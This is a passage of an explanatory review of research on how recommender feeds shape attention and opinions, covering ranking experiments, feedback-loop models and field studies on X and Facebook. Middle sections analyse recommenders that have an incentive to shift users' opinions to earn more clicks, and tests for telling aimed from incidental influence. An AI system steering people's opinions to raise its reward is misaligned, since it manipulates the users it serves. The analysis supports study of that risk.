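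Competition can reduce this power. In one simplified model by Hardt and colleagues, two companies offer perfect substitutes to people who always choose the better deal, and neither company has any performative power. Personalization increases the power, and a monopolist that can treat every individual differently has the most the model allows. The result for competing companies may not apply to social media, where leaving a platform usually means leaving behind the people on it. But it suggests that the channel's influence depends partly on how easily people can get their information elsewhere.

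Hardt and colleagues use the effect of position to measure performative power in practice. A platform can always swap two items it shows, so its power is at least as large as the effect of that swap on what people choose, and larger if some other change would do more. This estimate assumes that what one person sees doesn't affect what another person does, which is more plausible for search advertisements than for a social feed. In an earlier study of search advertising, the top two places differed by 0.0048 clicks per appearance of an ad, or about 21%.

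The measured effect is larger for ordinary search results. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt used a browser extension that rearranged people's results in the background while they searched as usual. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, reports that consistently moving the first result down distorted its traffic by as much as 66%. The survey treats this figure as a conservative lower bound on the performative power of online search, and suggests that such measurements could inform antitrust cases about how platforms arrange results.

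Someone searching for a restaurant would often be equally happy with any of the first few results, so a large effect on clicks doesn't imply a large effect on the person.

### From attention to preference

The main weakness of the case so far is that its evidence doesn't show lasting change in people. Reading the top post instead of the sixth doesn't make someone a different person, and on Reddit it didn't even change what people thought of the posts. The music market is no better evidence, because its participants used it only briefly. The median visitor listened to one song and downloaded none, according to Salganik and colleagues' supplementary material.

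Other experiments measured people's preferences directly. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, asked people in a laboratory to rate television programs and jokes. Participants first saw what they believed was a recommender's prediction of how much they would like each one, but the researchers had altered some of the predictions. People who saw a higher prediction gave a higher rating, even though they had just watched the program or read the joke. The effect was proportional to the size of the alteration and depended on how reliable people thought the system was.

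The researchers chose the displayed ratings, so no engagement target was involved. But a displayed rating is a claim about an item, which goes beyond selecting the item or moving it up a list. A person who can't decide between three stars and four may also copy the system's rating without having enjoyed the program any more. On a working platform, copied ratings would still matter, because the recommender would learn from ratings it had helped produce.

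The best-known evidence that the order of results can change opinions comes from search engines. *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) and Its Possible Impact on the Outcomes of Elections* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants used a mock search engine to read about the candidates in an election. All could open the same pages, but the order favored one candidate for some participants and a rival for others. Epstein and Robertson concluded that a biased order could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and that many people showed no awareness of the bias.

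*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), by Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues, found the effect again among 3,600 people from 39 countries. The number of people supporting the favored candidate rose by 39%, so a candidate who began with half the participants would end with about 70% of them. A warning that the results were biased reduced the shift to 22%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 14%. Only alternating between pages that favored each candidate eliminated the shift.

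These effects are large, but the conditions favored them. The American experiments used an Australian election, so participants knew little about it beforehand, and they stated their preferences immediately after reading. The music market experiment used unknown bands for a similar reason. People are probably much easier to influence when they have no settled view than on questions they have argued about for years.

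In an independent test, *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws and colleagues (2021) gave people with mild opinions on debated topics search results that were balanced overall, and varied how strongly the ranking favored one side. They found no effect of order alone on how much people's attitudes changed. In an exploratory analysis, people tended to move towards the view supported by most of the pages they had opened.

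The two sets of results are compatible if order works mainly by changing what people read. A biased ranking has a large effect on someone who opens only the first few pages, and much less on someone who reads widely enough to see both sides. Choosing what people see still influences them, but in a more limited way, and a feed has more scope to do this than a search page. A person searching for information on a candidate can keep going until the results become balanced. Someone scrolling through a feed usually isn't looking for anything in particular and has no obvious way of knowing what they missed.

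None of these experiments shows that the change lasts. To test that, researchers need to follow people for weeks or months, as they have by switching users of live platforms to chronological feeds. The shorter experiments do establish that order can affect choices, and sometimes opinions, even when no system benefits from the effect.

### Following without engagement ranking

A feed may also have lasting effects through the accounts people follow. This is hard to study with real people because researchers would need to run whole platforms side by side. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, instead simulated a platform with 500 users played by a large language model. Each user had a persona, including age, income, religion and politics, based on a respondent to a survey of American voters.

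At each of 10,000 steps, the simulation picked a user, who could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers. In the basic version, the strangers' posts were ones that many users had reposted. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes to the platform, including showing the strangers' posts in chronological order.

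The chronological version spread attention much more evenly. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. The most-followed account had about 200 followers in the basic version and 56 in the chronological one, while the average stayed at 6.9. Already being popular no longer gave a post extra exposure, the way it had for the top songs in the sorted music worlds.

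But the chronological order didn't reduce partisan clustering. In the basic version, about 92% of follows were between users on the same political side, and this hardly changed. More partisan users already had slightly more influence, measured by followers (a correlation of 0.11) and reposts (0.09), and both correlations increased after the change. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the posts around them are ordinary.

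They conclude that the problems of social media may come more from its basic structure than from its algorithms, and they describe their basic platform as having no recommendation algorithm. That description is somewhat misleading, because half of what users saw there was a selection of popular posts, though this selection was not optimized for anything. The comparison is therefore between two simple rules, popularity and recency. It shows that switching from one to the other can greatly change who gains influence, even when neither rule is trained to optimize a target.

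The clustering is weaker evidence for the channel explanation. It persisted under both rules, which suggests that engagement ranking didn't cause it, but the feed may not have caused it either. The simulated users may have preferred people on their own side and followed them whenever they appeared. When Larooij and Törnberg showed the simulated users more posts from the other side, the users still engaged mainly with people who agreed with them.

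Designers can also choose a ranking rule to produce a particular effect. In an earlier simulation, *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues, 2023) tested a "bridging" feed, which favored posts liked by members of the opposing party, against two feeds that ranked posts by likes and comments. The bridging feed led to more conversation between the parties, and that conversation was less toxic. The 2025 simulation tested a different bridging rule, which favored posts whose language showed empathy and reasoning. This rule weakened the link between extremity and influence and slightly increased follows across party lines, but it also concentrated attention on fewer posts.

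The obvious problem with both simulations is that none of the users were people. A language model asked to play a Republican may behave more like the Republicans people write about than like the ones who answer surveys. Larooij and Törnberg repeated the basic simulation with two other models and got the same broad pattern, but those models learned from similar text and may share the same biases. They also found that hiding users' biographies made little difference to the clustering, so the models weren't just matching descriptions of one another, although a user's posts could still have revealed their politics.

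Each result is also an average over only five runs, and Larooij and Törnberg present their findings as a starting point for further work. The fall in inequality is the most believable result, because it was large and the music market showed a similar effect with real people. The finding that extremity and influence became more strongly linked is less certain, because the correlation was weak to begin with and the explanation for the change is a guess.

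If it holds up, it also shows that a rule with no target can favor the same sort of person throughout a platform. In the music market, by contrast, every sorted world had hits, but chance early downloads helped decide which songs they were, so the same rule pushed people towards different songs in different worlds. Both influences come from the channel, but they would affect a society differently. If the pushes differ at random between groups, many will cancel out across a population. A rule that favors the same kind of post in every feed can shift the whole population one way, whether its designers chose it to raise engagement or only because it was simple.

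## The case that target and channel work together

The channel explains how a feed can influence people, but not why it would keep pushing many of them in the same direction for months. The target supplies a direction, but it affects nobody until a system uses it to decide what people see. On a third view, the channel determines how much a recommender system can influence people (which performative power measures), the target determines the direction of that influence, and retraining links the two. Engineers keep updating the system on records of how people responded to what it had already chosen for them.

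### Show, record, retrain, show

*When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a post for general readers by researchers at Facebook, describes this loop. The system first shows a user a varied set of items. It records which ones she responds to, updates its estimate of her tastes, and makes a narrower selection the next time. Seeing the items also makes her like some of them slightly more, so she responds more strongly to the narrower selection, and the next update narrows it again. In the post's illustration, the feed goes from items of every color to green and blue ones, then to only blue ones.

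The loop can continue because the user's tastes change along with the system's estimate of them. If only the estimate changed, the loop would stop once the estimate was accurate. But each update changes what the user sees, which changes her tastes, so the estimate may never match them. This can happen even if the system does not plan ahead.

### When interest settles and when it runs away

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, worked out when such a loop comes to rest. They represent a user's interest in an item by a number μ, which is positive if she likes the item and negative if she doesn't. They begin with a feed that shows one item over and over. This leaves the recommender nothing to choose, so any pattern in μ comes from the user. In the simplest version, each showing changes her interest by a fixed rule:

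μ(next) = (1 + k) × μ(now) + b

If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k wherever it starts. With k = −0.5 and b = 1, a user who starts at 10 moves to 6, then 4, then 3, while one who starts at 0 moves to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. Both approach 2. People who tire of a favorite song but warm to an unfamiliar one behave like this.

If k is positive, any gap between a user's interest and the balance point grows. With k = 0.5 and b = −1, the balance point is still 2, but a user who starts at 3 moves to 3.5, 4.25 and 5.4, and one who starts at 1 moves to 0.5, −0.25 and −1.4, so two people who began with similar tastes end up at opposite extremes. Jiang and colleagues call interest degenerate when it moves without limit from where it began. They also prove a version with random variation, in which interest almost surely runs to one extreme or the other if, roughly, strong liking tends to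 grow, strong dislike tends to deepen, and no single step is too large.

Which kind of rule describes real people is an empirical question, and the answer may differ by subject. The same person could easily have a positive k for politics and a negative k for recipes.

Jiang and colleagues then simulated recommenders that choose five items out of 100 at each step. The user is more likely to click on items that interest her, and her interest in an item shifts slightly one way if she clicks and the other way if she doesn't. The size of the shift varies between items. A recommender that chose at random still moved the user's interests, but more slowly than any other. One that had perfect information about her current interests, and showed her the five items she liked most, moved them much faster. The fastest picked the items that shifted her interest most per click, a strategy that also gets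 the most clicks in the long run.

The random recommender has a channel but no target. It changes users slowly, partly because each item appears in only about one selection in twenty, while the other recommenders repeatedly select the same few items.

Two more recommenders learned only from past clicks, using standard methods that balance showing items with a good record against trying items they have rarely shown. Neither method accounts for the user changing, yet both narrowed to the items whose appeal grew most with exposure. If a user likes an item more each time she sees it, the item collects more and more clicks, so a system that shows more of whatever gets clicked will tend to find it. This is the best illustration of the third view, because the recommender changes the user in a way that increases clicks without predicting that she will change.

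Recommenders affect which of their users' interests grow. Jiang and colleagues understate this role when they conclude that users' own dynamics determine whether their interests degenerate, and that a recommender can only speed up or slow down the process.

Random exploration and a supply of new items both slowed the drift, but a little randomness sped it up for the recommender that showed the user her current favorites. This happened because the randomness turned up items with faster drift that the system had not been showing. Larger amounts of randomness helped. New items help because a feed can then limit how often it shows any one item, but it can guarantee this only if the pool grows at least in proportion to time. Otherwise it has to repeat some item without limit. Even with such growth, the two recommenders that had perfect information about the user drove her interests to extremes.

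An "item" in the model can be a single post or a whole category, such as politics or fitness. New categories appear very slowly, so a social platform's constant supply of new posts may not solve the problem.

### Facebook's model of preference amplification

The technical paper behind Facebook's post is Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*. It criticizes the earlier model for treating items as unrelated, when recommenders depend on using a response to one item as evidence about similar ones. In the new model, each item has a list of features, x, and the system keeps a matching list of the user's estimated tastes, u. Multiplying each taste by the corresponding feature and adding up the results gives the item's score, s. The system then predicts that the user will like the item with probability

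σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

so a score of zero means 50%. It chooses items at random but favors high scores, and a setting called β determines how strongly.

The user's true probability of liking the item differs a little from the prediction:

true probability = σ(s) + γ × α × r(s)

Here γ measures how impressionable the user is, and α keeps the result between 0 and 1. The drift function r(s) has the same sign as the score, so people like what suits them somewhat more than the system expects, and everything else somewhat less. The drift fades at very high and very low scores, where people already have firm opinions.

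If an item has a score of 0.5 and a user has γ = 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance that she will like it, but the true probability is about 79%. Her responses lead the system to raise its estimate, but by the time it predicts 79%, the true probability is about 85%. Each update only improves the system's predictions of her present responses, and nothing in its training rewards changing her.

Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this process has no stable resting point if the items' features vary enough. The only resting point is where the system has estimated no tastes at all, and any other estimate grows in overall size with every update. The proof depends heavily on how tastes are assumed to drift. If people tired of what suited them, r(s) would have the opposite sign and their responses would pull the estimates back. So the proof shows what happens if people reinforce their own tastes,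 but it isn't evidence that they do.

In simulations that started from real ratings of films and songs, the predicted probabilities moved towards 1 for things the user liked and towards 0 for the rest. A higher β made the system concentrate faster on items resembling what the user seemed to like at first. More impressionable users drifted further. In other simulations, users began with a leaning towards a rare kind of "problematic" content. Their chance of seeing it kept rising even when it made up only 0.1% of the items, because ordinary items that suited the same users also led them to it. Removing most of the problematic items therefore didn't stop the rise.

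Making the system update its estimates more slowly reduced the amplification. Slower updating changes only the retraining between the target and the channel, so this result is good evidence that retraining is a separate part of the cause, at least in the model.

Changing the learning rate of a working system was impractical, so Kalimeris and colleagues tried a simpler intervention on Facebook. They identified people for whom borderline nudity, which broke no rules, averaged over 25% of the videos they saw in a week. For about 37,000 of them, they cut the scores of such videos to a tenth, and they left a similar group alone. Over three weeks, the treated group saw progressively less of this content than the other group, and its overall interaction, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%.

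Exposure fell, as expected, because the researchers had cut the scores, but interaction rose. If the feed had been steering these people towards whatever earned the most engagement, overriding it should have reduced engagement. The loop seems more likely to have pushed the feed beyond what they wanted. This is only suggestive, because platforms optimize for more than likes and comments, and the experiment didn't measure anyone's tastes.

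### Users as part of the loop

A recommender that learns from users' responses also gives them some control over it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decide deliberately whether to open something but impulsively how long to stay. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but has trouble turning off a favorite singer. If she typically listens to the singer for 20 minutes and to calm music for 10, the platform gains more from recommending the singer unless she declines those recommendations more than half the time.

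With each refusal, she gives up some enjoyment now to get better recommendations later. Shirali finds that every type of user has a critical horizon. Users who look further ahead than this can steer the algorithm towards their interests, while for the rest the algorithm's objective prevails. Giving people a way to signal disinterest that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, can shorten the necessary horizon considerably. The model keeps the user's interests fixed during a session, so it's about who controls the feed rather than how the feed changes users.

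Real users' choices may also explain some conflicting evidence about extreme content. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West point out in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* that automated audits, which blindly follow recommendations, end up at increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content. Studies of what real people do online suggest that they mostly reach extreme content in other ways than through recommendations, such as links from other websites. An audit keeps the loop going by accepting every suggestion, which most people presumably don't do.

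### Drawing the incentive

The loop makes it harder to tell aimed influence from incidental influence, since a system that never looks ahead can still move people in a profitable direction. One approach is to examine the system's incentives before its behavior. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, propose doing this with a causal diagram. A square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for the quantity it maximizes, and circles for everything else, with arrows running from causes to effects.

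Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, apply the method to a system that recommends posts to maximize clicks. Its designers want it to suit each user's interests, but they don't want it to use polarizing posts to make clicks more predictable. The user's original opinions inform the system's model of her, which informs its choice of posts. The posts then affect clicks in two ways:

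posts → clicks

posts → influenced opinions → clicks

The second chain is the worrying one. Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if controlling that variable is a means to a higher score. To check, they imagine that the system could choose a post solely for its effect on the user's opinions, with all the post's other effects held as they were. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, some such choice would change the expected number of clicks:

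E[clicks, with opinions as post d would leave them] ≠ E[clicks]

They prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the quantity being maximized. The influenced opinions lie on such a chain, but the original opinions don't, because the system can't alter them.

If posts changed people's opinions but those opinions had no further effect on clicks, the change would be a side effect, and the system would have no incentive to control opinions, however much they changed. This distinction between incentives and side effects is close to the one between aimed and incidental influence. But a chain of arrows in a diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. The diagrams contain no quantities and, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, can't be used to compare the strength of different incentives.

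### Rewarding the original user's clicks

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive to change users' opinions by changing what the system maximizes. Engineers would reward it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. Changing those opinions would then not increase the system's reward. The system would still have an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it would still choose posts that suited the user.

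They require the model to predict what the original user would click, without including the effect of posts she saw earlier. They suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered individually.

A variation on the earlier two-round example shows why this condition matters. Suppose an unchanged user clicks a heated item with probability 0.6 and a calm one with probability 0.5. After she sees a heated item, her probability of clicking another rises to 0.8, while her probability of clicking a calm one stays at 0.5. Engineers train a predictor on the two-round histories of past users. Given a new user's original opinions, it predicts 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 clicks for two heated items, 1.1 for one of each and 1.0 for two calm ones. A system that maximizes these predictions will show heated items twice. The new user's own change doesn't affect the system's reward, but the prediction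 uses 0.8 for the second heated item because heated items changed past users.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection to the repair. Its diagrams add a second layer, with a node for the rule that governs each variable. If the predictor learned from past users, the rule for how people's opinions change affects the rule for predicting clicks, which affects the policy the system learns. If people had reacted differently to heated items, the system would have learned to show something else. The system's influence can therefore still be aimed, even though the original diagram contains no chain from influenced opinions to the reward.

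Tom Everitt is an author of both papers. According to the reply, the earlier one was probably about a different kind of predictor, but the original diagram looks the same for both kinds. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such diagrams are reliable only when the rules for everything except the system's decisions don't depend on other rules in the diagram.

A predictor that meets the condition gives 0.6 clicks for each heated item and 0.5 for each calm one, whatever people do after seeing them. Two heated items then have an expected total of 1.2 clicks, so the system still shows them to everyone. Even a perfect version of the repair would only make the system's influence incidental, and every user would still change.

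A perfect version would also be hard to build, because engineers would need records of people the feed had not yet influenced, and most users of a large platform have used it for years.

### A test for aimed influence

Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would learn to behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block water as well as a valve does, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They propose this adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence, which is the same idea as aimed influence.

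The two-round example shows how the test works. The table gives the total expected clicks for each sequence, first with the original change in users and then with a change that cuts their clicks on every item to 0.2.

| Items shown | Change raises heated clicks to 0.8 | Change cuts all clicks to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heated, heated | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Heated, calm | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Calm, heated | 1.1 | 1.1 |
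| Calm, calm | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With the original change, a myopic system opens with a heated item because 0.6 is higher than 0.5. A far-sighted system also opens with one, because 1.4 is the highest total. Both then show another heated item, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the feed.

When the change in the user reduces clicks instead, the far-sighted system switches to a calm opening, which gets 1.1 clicks instead of 0.8. The myopic system still opens with a heated item because its first-round calculation hasn't changed. The far-sighted system had therefore been choosing the heated opening for its effect on the user, while the myopic system changed the user only as a side effect.

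Switching doesn't protect the user for long. The far-sighted system shows her a heated item in the second round, when there are no later clicks to lose, and this changes her anyway. The test detects whether the system's influence depends on the payoff, and a system can respond to the payoff without benefiting the user.

The test also depends on which clicks the change reduces. Suppose it reduces clicks only on heated items, and calm ones stay at 0.5. Showing a heated item and then a calm one still yields 1.1, the same as the reverse order. The far-sighted system gains nothing by switching, so the test could miss an aimed influence.

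Retraining can also have the opposite effect and make a myopic system look aimed. Suppose again that the change cuts only heated clicks to 0.2, and that the myopic system can't distinguish changed users from unchanged ones. It shows each user two heated items and records click rates of 0.6 and then 0.2, an average of 0.4. Occasional trials of calm items give a rate of 0.5. After retraining on these records, the system switches to calm items and stops changing new users. It still doesn't compare possible futures, but its estimate of immediate clicks now reflects the later drop, so retraining has made its influence on users depend on the payoff.

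### What the test needs in practice

The test has to include the process that produced the system. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a heater that someone has altered to cool the room. The existing thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built a different one if they had known about the change. Similarly, a recommender that has finished training will keep showing the same things when users start responding differently. Testing it in that state would make almost any influence look incidental, so engineers must let it retrain.

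In a commercial feed, the process includes the company as well as the software. Suppose a company tests the myopic system from the table against a version that opens with calm items, and the change in users cuts all clicks to 0.2. The calm version gets 1.1 clicks per user and the original gets 0.8, so the company keeps the calm one. The company and the system together have adapted, though the myopic system does not adapt by itself. Whether the influence counts as aimed therefore depends on whether the investigator tests the system alone or together with the company.

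The hardest requirement is to change how exposure affects people's later responses while leaving their immediate responses alone. Nobody can do this to real users at will. Engineers could instead alter the training records, for instance by replacing the click counts that follow heated items with the lower counts a different sort of user would have produced. They would then retrain one copy of the system on the real records and another on the altered ones, wait until both had settled, and compare the items each copy recommended to many similar users. Outsiders can't do this because they have neither the records nor the means to retrain the system.

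Kenton and colleagues worked through their recommender example on paper. Facebook's three-week experiment used a live system, but the researchers overrode the scores of certain videos and did not alter the system's incentive to change its users. It would be easier to test that incentive on simulated users built from real records, using a model of changing preferences like the one Carroll and colleagues trained. Engineers could then vary the effect of exposure as they liked. The result would show whether a training method produces aimed influence on the simulated users, but would apply to the real platform only as far as the simulation captured how people there change.

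## What field experiments find when the ranking rule changes

On a live platform, the best way to separate the effect of what a recommender optimizes from the effect of its choosing what people see would be to change the formula that scores posts, keep the same pool of posts, and follow people long enough to see whether they change. Few experiments do this. Moving someone to a chronological feed removes the engagement target, but it can also remove every post from accounts they don't follow. Any effect could then come from the new scoring rule or from the smaller pool.

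### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". That summer, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The researchers worked without X's cooperation, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three quarters of them had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest the chronological one. The experiment therefore tested the effect of switching the algorithm on for existing users of the chronological feed, as well as switching it off for existing users of the algorithmic feed.

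Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of attitudes to policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The questions covered which issues people thought most urgent, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. A small sample can't explain this, since the switch-off comparison had three times as many participants as the switch-on comparison. Neither switch had a detectable effect on partisanship or on affective polarization, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

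The raw percentages for each group show the asymmetry.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

On both questions of opinion, the people who stayed chronological stand apart and the other three groups are close together. Seven weeks of the algorithmic feed brought newcomers about level with its regular users, and seven weeks without it hardly moved the regular users at all. (Chance decided who switched, but not who had been using which feed beforehand, so comparisons between the left and right halves of the table are only suggestive.)

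Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry partly by the accounts people follow. The algorithmic feed shows people accounts they don't follow, and some people then follow them. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. To isolate the effect of these follows, the researchers compared what people's chronological feeds would contain at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had never switched. Someone who then switched the algorithm off would keep those follows. People who already used the algorithm had presumably built up similar follows before the experiment, so switching it off left much of its earlier influence in place.

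This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Nobody switched the algorithm on and then off for the same people, so Gauthier and colleagues inferred the persistence from two different groups. The chronological users had also chosen their feed. Reweighting the groups to match on characteristics such as age and education didn't remove the asymmetry, but the researchers acknowledge that a trait like the desire for control could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one. Follows also probably don't explain the whole shift in opinion, because the share of people following any conservative account rose by less than four percentage points. Much of the shift probably came from posts the algorithm selected, and it isn't obvious why regular users' opinions didn't drift back once that selection stopped.

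The experiment doesn't isolate the target either, because the switch changed the scoring rule and the pool together. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organizations supplied 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed, against 27% in the chronological one, and political activists supplied 27%, against 22%. Some of these differences must come from ranking by predicted engagement, and some from including accounts the user didn't follow. The 0.12 therefore measures the combined effect of both changes. A third group that saw the wider pool in chronological order would have separated them.

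### What the ranking favored

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* found that right-leaning accounts got extra visibility on X, but the difference disappeared after the researchers allowed for how agitating each account's posts were, whether it had a verification badge, and whether Elon Musk, the platform's owner, had replied to it or reposted it. The ranking may have rewarded agitation and closeness to Musk, which right-leaning accounts had more of, rather than favoring conservatives directly. The analysis describes what appeared in feeds and can't prove what caused it. If this explanation is right, the same ranking could have pushed readers to the left in a year when left-leaning accounts were more agitating and closer to Musk.

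The same analysis also measured how much each feed separated 188 left-leaning participants from 188 right-leaning ones. It linked any two people who saw the same account and scored how much the links stayed within one political side, from 0 (no such tendency) to 1 (complete separation). The chronological feed scored higher, at 0.15 compared with 0.06 for the engagement feed, most likely because people follow their own side.

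It was also much less concentrated. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean that a few accounts reach a large share of people, the chronological feed scored 0.24 and the engagement feed 0.46. Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 participants and in the engagement feeds of 179. Larooij and Törnberg's simulated users behaved similarly: a chronological order spread attention more evenly but did nothing to reduce partisan clustering. (A simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted to Italian Twitter data, did predict less segregation under a chronological feed, though by a different measure.)

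A user who turns off engagement ranking may stop seeing the handful of accounts that everyone else sees, but their feed may also become more like the feeds of people who agree with them. A reformer worried about separation between parties could reasonably want the opposite change from one worried about the power of a few loud accounts.

### The null result on Facebook and Instagram

A much larger chronological-feed experiment around the 2020 election, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, found no effect on attitudes. About 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram took part from October to December, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school at the lead researcher's university. The experiment changed the scoring rule but left participants' friends, Pages and groups the same.

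People spent less time on the platform when their feed was chronological. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), a summary from one of the institutions behind the project, reports that participants on the default feed spent 73% more time each day than an average American user, while those on the chronological feed spent 37% more, or about a fifth less than the default group. But after three months, the researchers found no significant difference in affective polarization, issue polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

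Neither explanation easily accounts for this. If engagement ranking was continuously making people more hostile, removing it should have helped. And if changing what people see is enough to change them, a different selection should have had some effect.

One answer is that the selection changed less than the headline figures suggest. On Facebook, content from untrustworthy sources rose by 69%, but only from 2.6% to about 4.4% of the feed. Uncivil posts fell by 43%, from about 3.2% of the feed to 1.8%. Political content rose from 13.5% to about 15.6%, or about two more posts in every hundred. On X, the two feeds differed by about fifteen news posts in every hundred. That larger difference might help explain why switching the algorithm on had an effect at X, but it can't explain why switching it off there had none.

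Two related experiments changed the selection more deliberately. One removed every reshared post from some users' Facebook feeds, which cut political news by more than half. These users knew less about the news as a result, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. The other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), reduced content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. Both experiments changed what people saw without replacing engagement ranking as a whole, and over three months this affected people's knowledge more readily than their attitudes.

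In Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers, attributed this to political attitudes being "very sticky" and to people getting information from many places besides social media. He also said that people do something else with their time when a feed becomes less engaging. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that the chronological group spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. TikTok's ranking predicts how long people will watch, so the experiment replaced some of Facebook's engagement ranking with another company's.

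The participants' friends also stayed on the default feed, so, as Iyer notes, posts in a chronological feed still came from people whose own feeds the algorithm was ranking. If engagement ranking leads people to write angrier posts, those posts appear in chronological feeds too, and an experiment that changes one reader's feed at a time can't detect that effect. Milli and colleagues make the same point about effects on what users produce.

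Frances Haugen, the former Facebook product manager who leaked thousands of internal documents in 2021, raised an objection that anticipated the X result. She told reporters that by the autumn of 2020, thousands of users had already joined enormous groups, which would have flooded a chronological feed with potentially problematic content (Stars and Stripes, 2023). On her account, the chronological feed reflected what had happened on the platform before the experiment began.

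The comparison feed also changed during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes after the election to reduce the spread of claims about voter fraud. For part of the experiment, the chronological feed was therefore being compared with a default feed that limited these claims more than usual. In a reply quoted by Courthouse News, the original researchers agreed that their results apply only to the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, but they stood by their overall conclusions. The criticism mostly affects the findings on misinformation and gives less reason to doubt the finding that attitudes did not change.

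### Ranking for something other than engagement

A chronological feed doesn't optimize for anything, so testing one can show what happens when engagement ranking is removed but not what happens when a feed optimizes for something else. Researchers have also tried ranking feeds for several other goals.

Milli and colleagues asked what a feed would look like if it showed people what they say they want. For each of 806 Twitter users, they collected the top ten tweets in the engagement feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about each one. Compared with the chronological tweets, the engagement tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and left readers feeling worse about the other political side (by 0.17). Users slightly preferred the engagement tweets overall, but they valued the political ones less than the political tweets in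 the chronological feed.

The researchers then built a third timeline from the same twenty or so tweets by picking the ten that each user most wanted to see. Only the rule for choosing from the pool changed, so this comparison comes closer than most studies to isolating the effect of the optimization target. But nobody used this timeline as a working feed, and the results concern immediate reactions to single tweets, so they can't show lasting change.

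The new timeline was less angry and less partisan than the engagement one. However, nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly between the two timelines. Ranking by what people say they want thus favors what they already agree with. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile one, hostility fell without any increase in agreeable content, so the problem may be fixable. Twitter had also picked about half of the available tweets for engagement, and a platform choosing from millions might find more civil posts from the other side.

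Piccardi and colleagues went further in 2025 by changing the feeds people were using on X. According to Gauthier and colleagues, a browser extension moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes up or down within the algorithmic feed. It reordered posts that X's own ranking had already selected. Stray and colleagues report that moving such posts down for ten days reduced affective polarization by about 2.1 degrees on a 100-point scale.

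This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that political feelings are too fixed for any feed to change. It also suggests why a chronological feed might not change those feelings when a smaller adjustment does. Chronological order changes the whole feed at once, removing some hostile posts and adding others. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the kind of post they had most reason to think was making people hostile. The experiment lasted only ten days, though, and the effect could fade.

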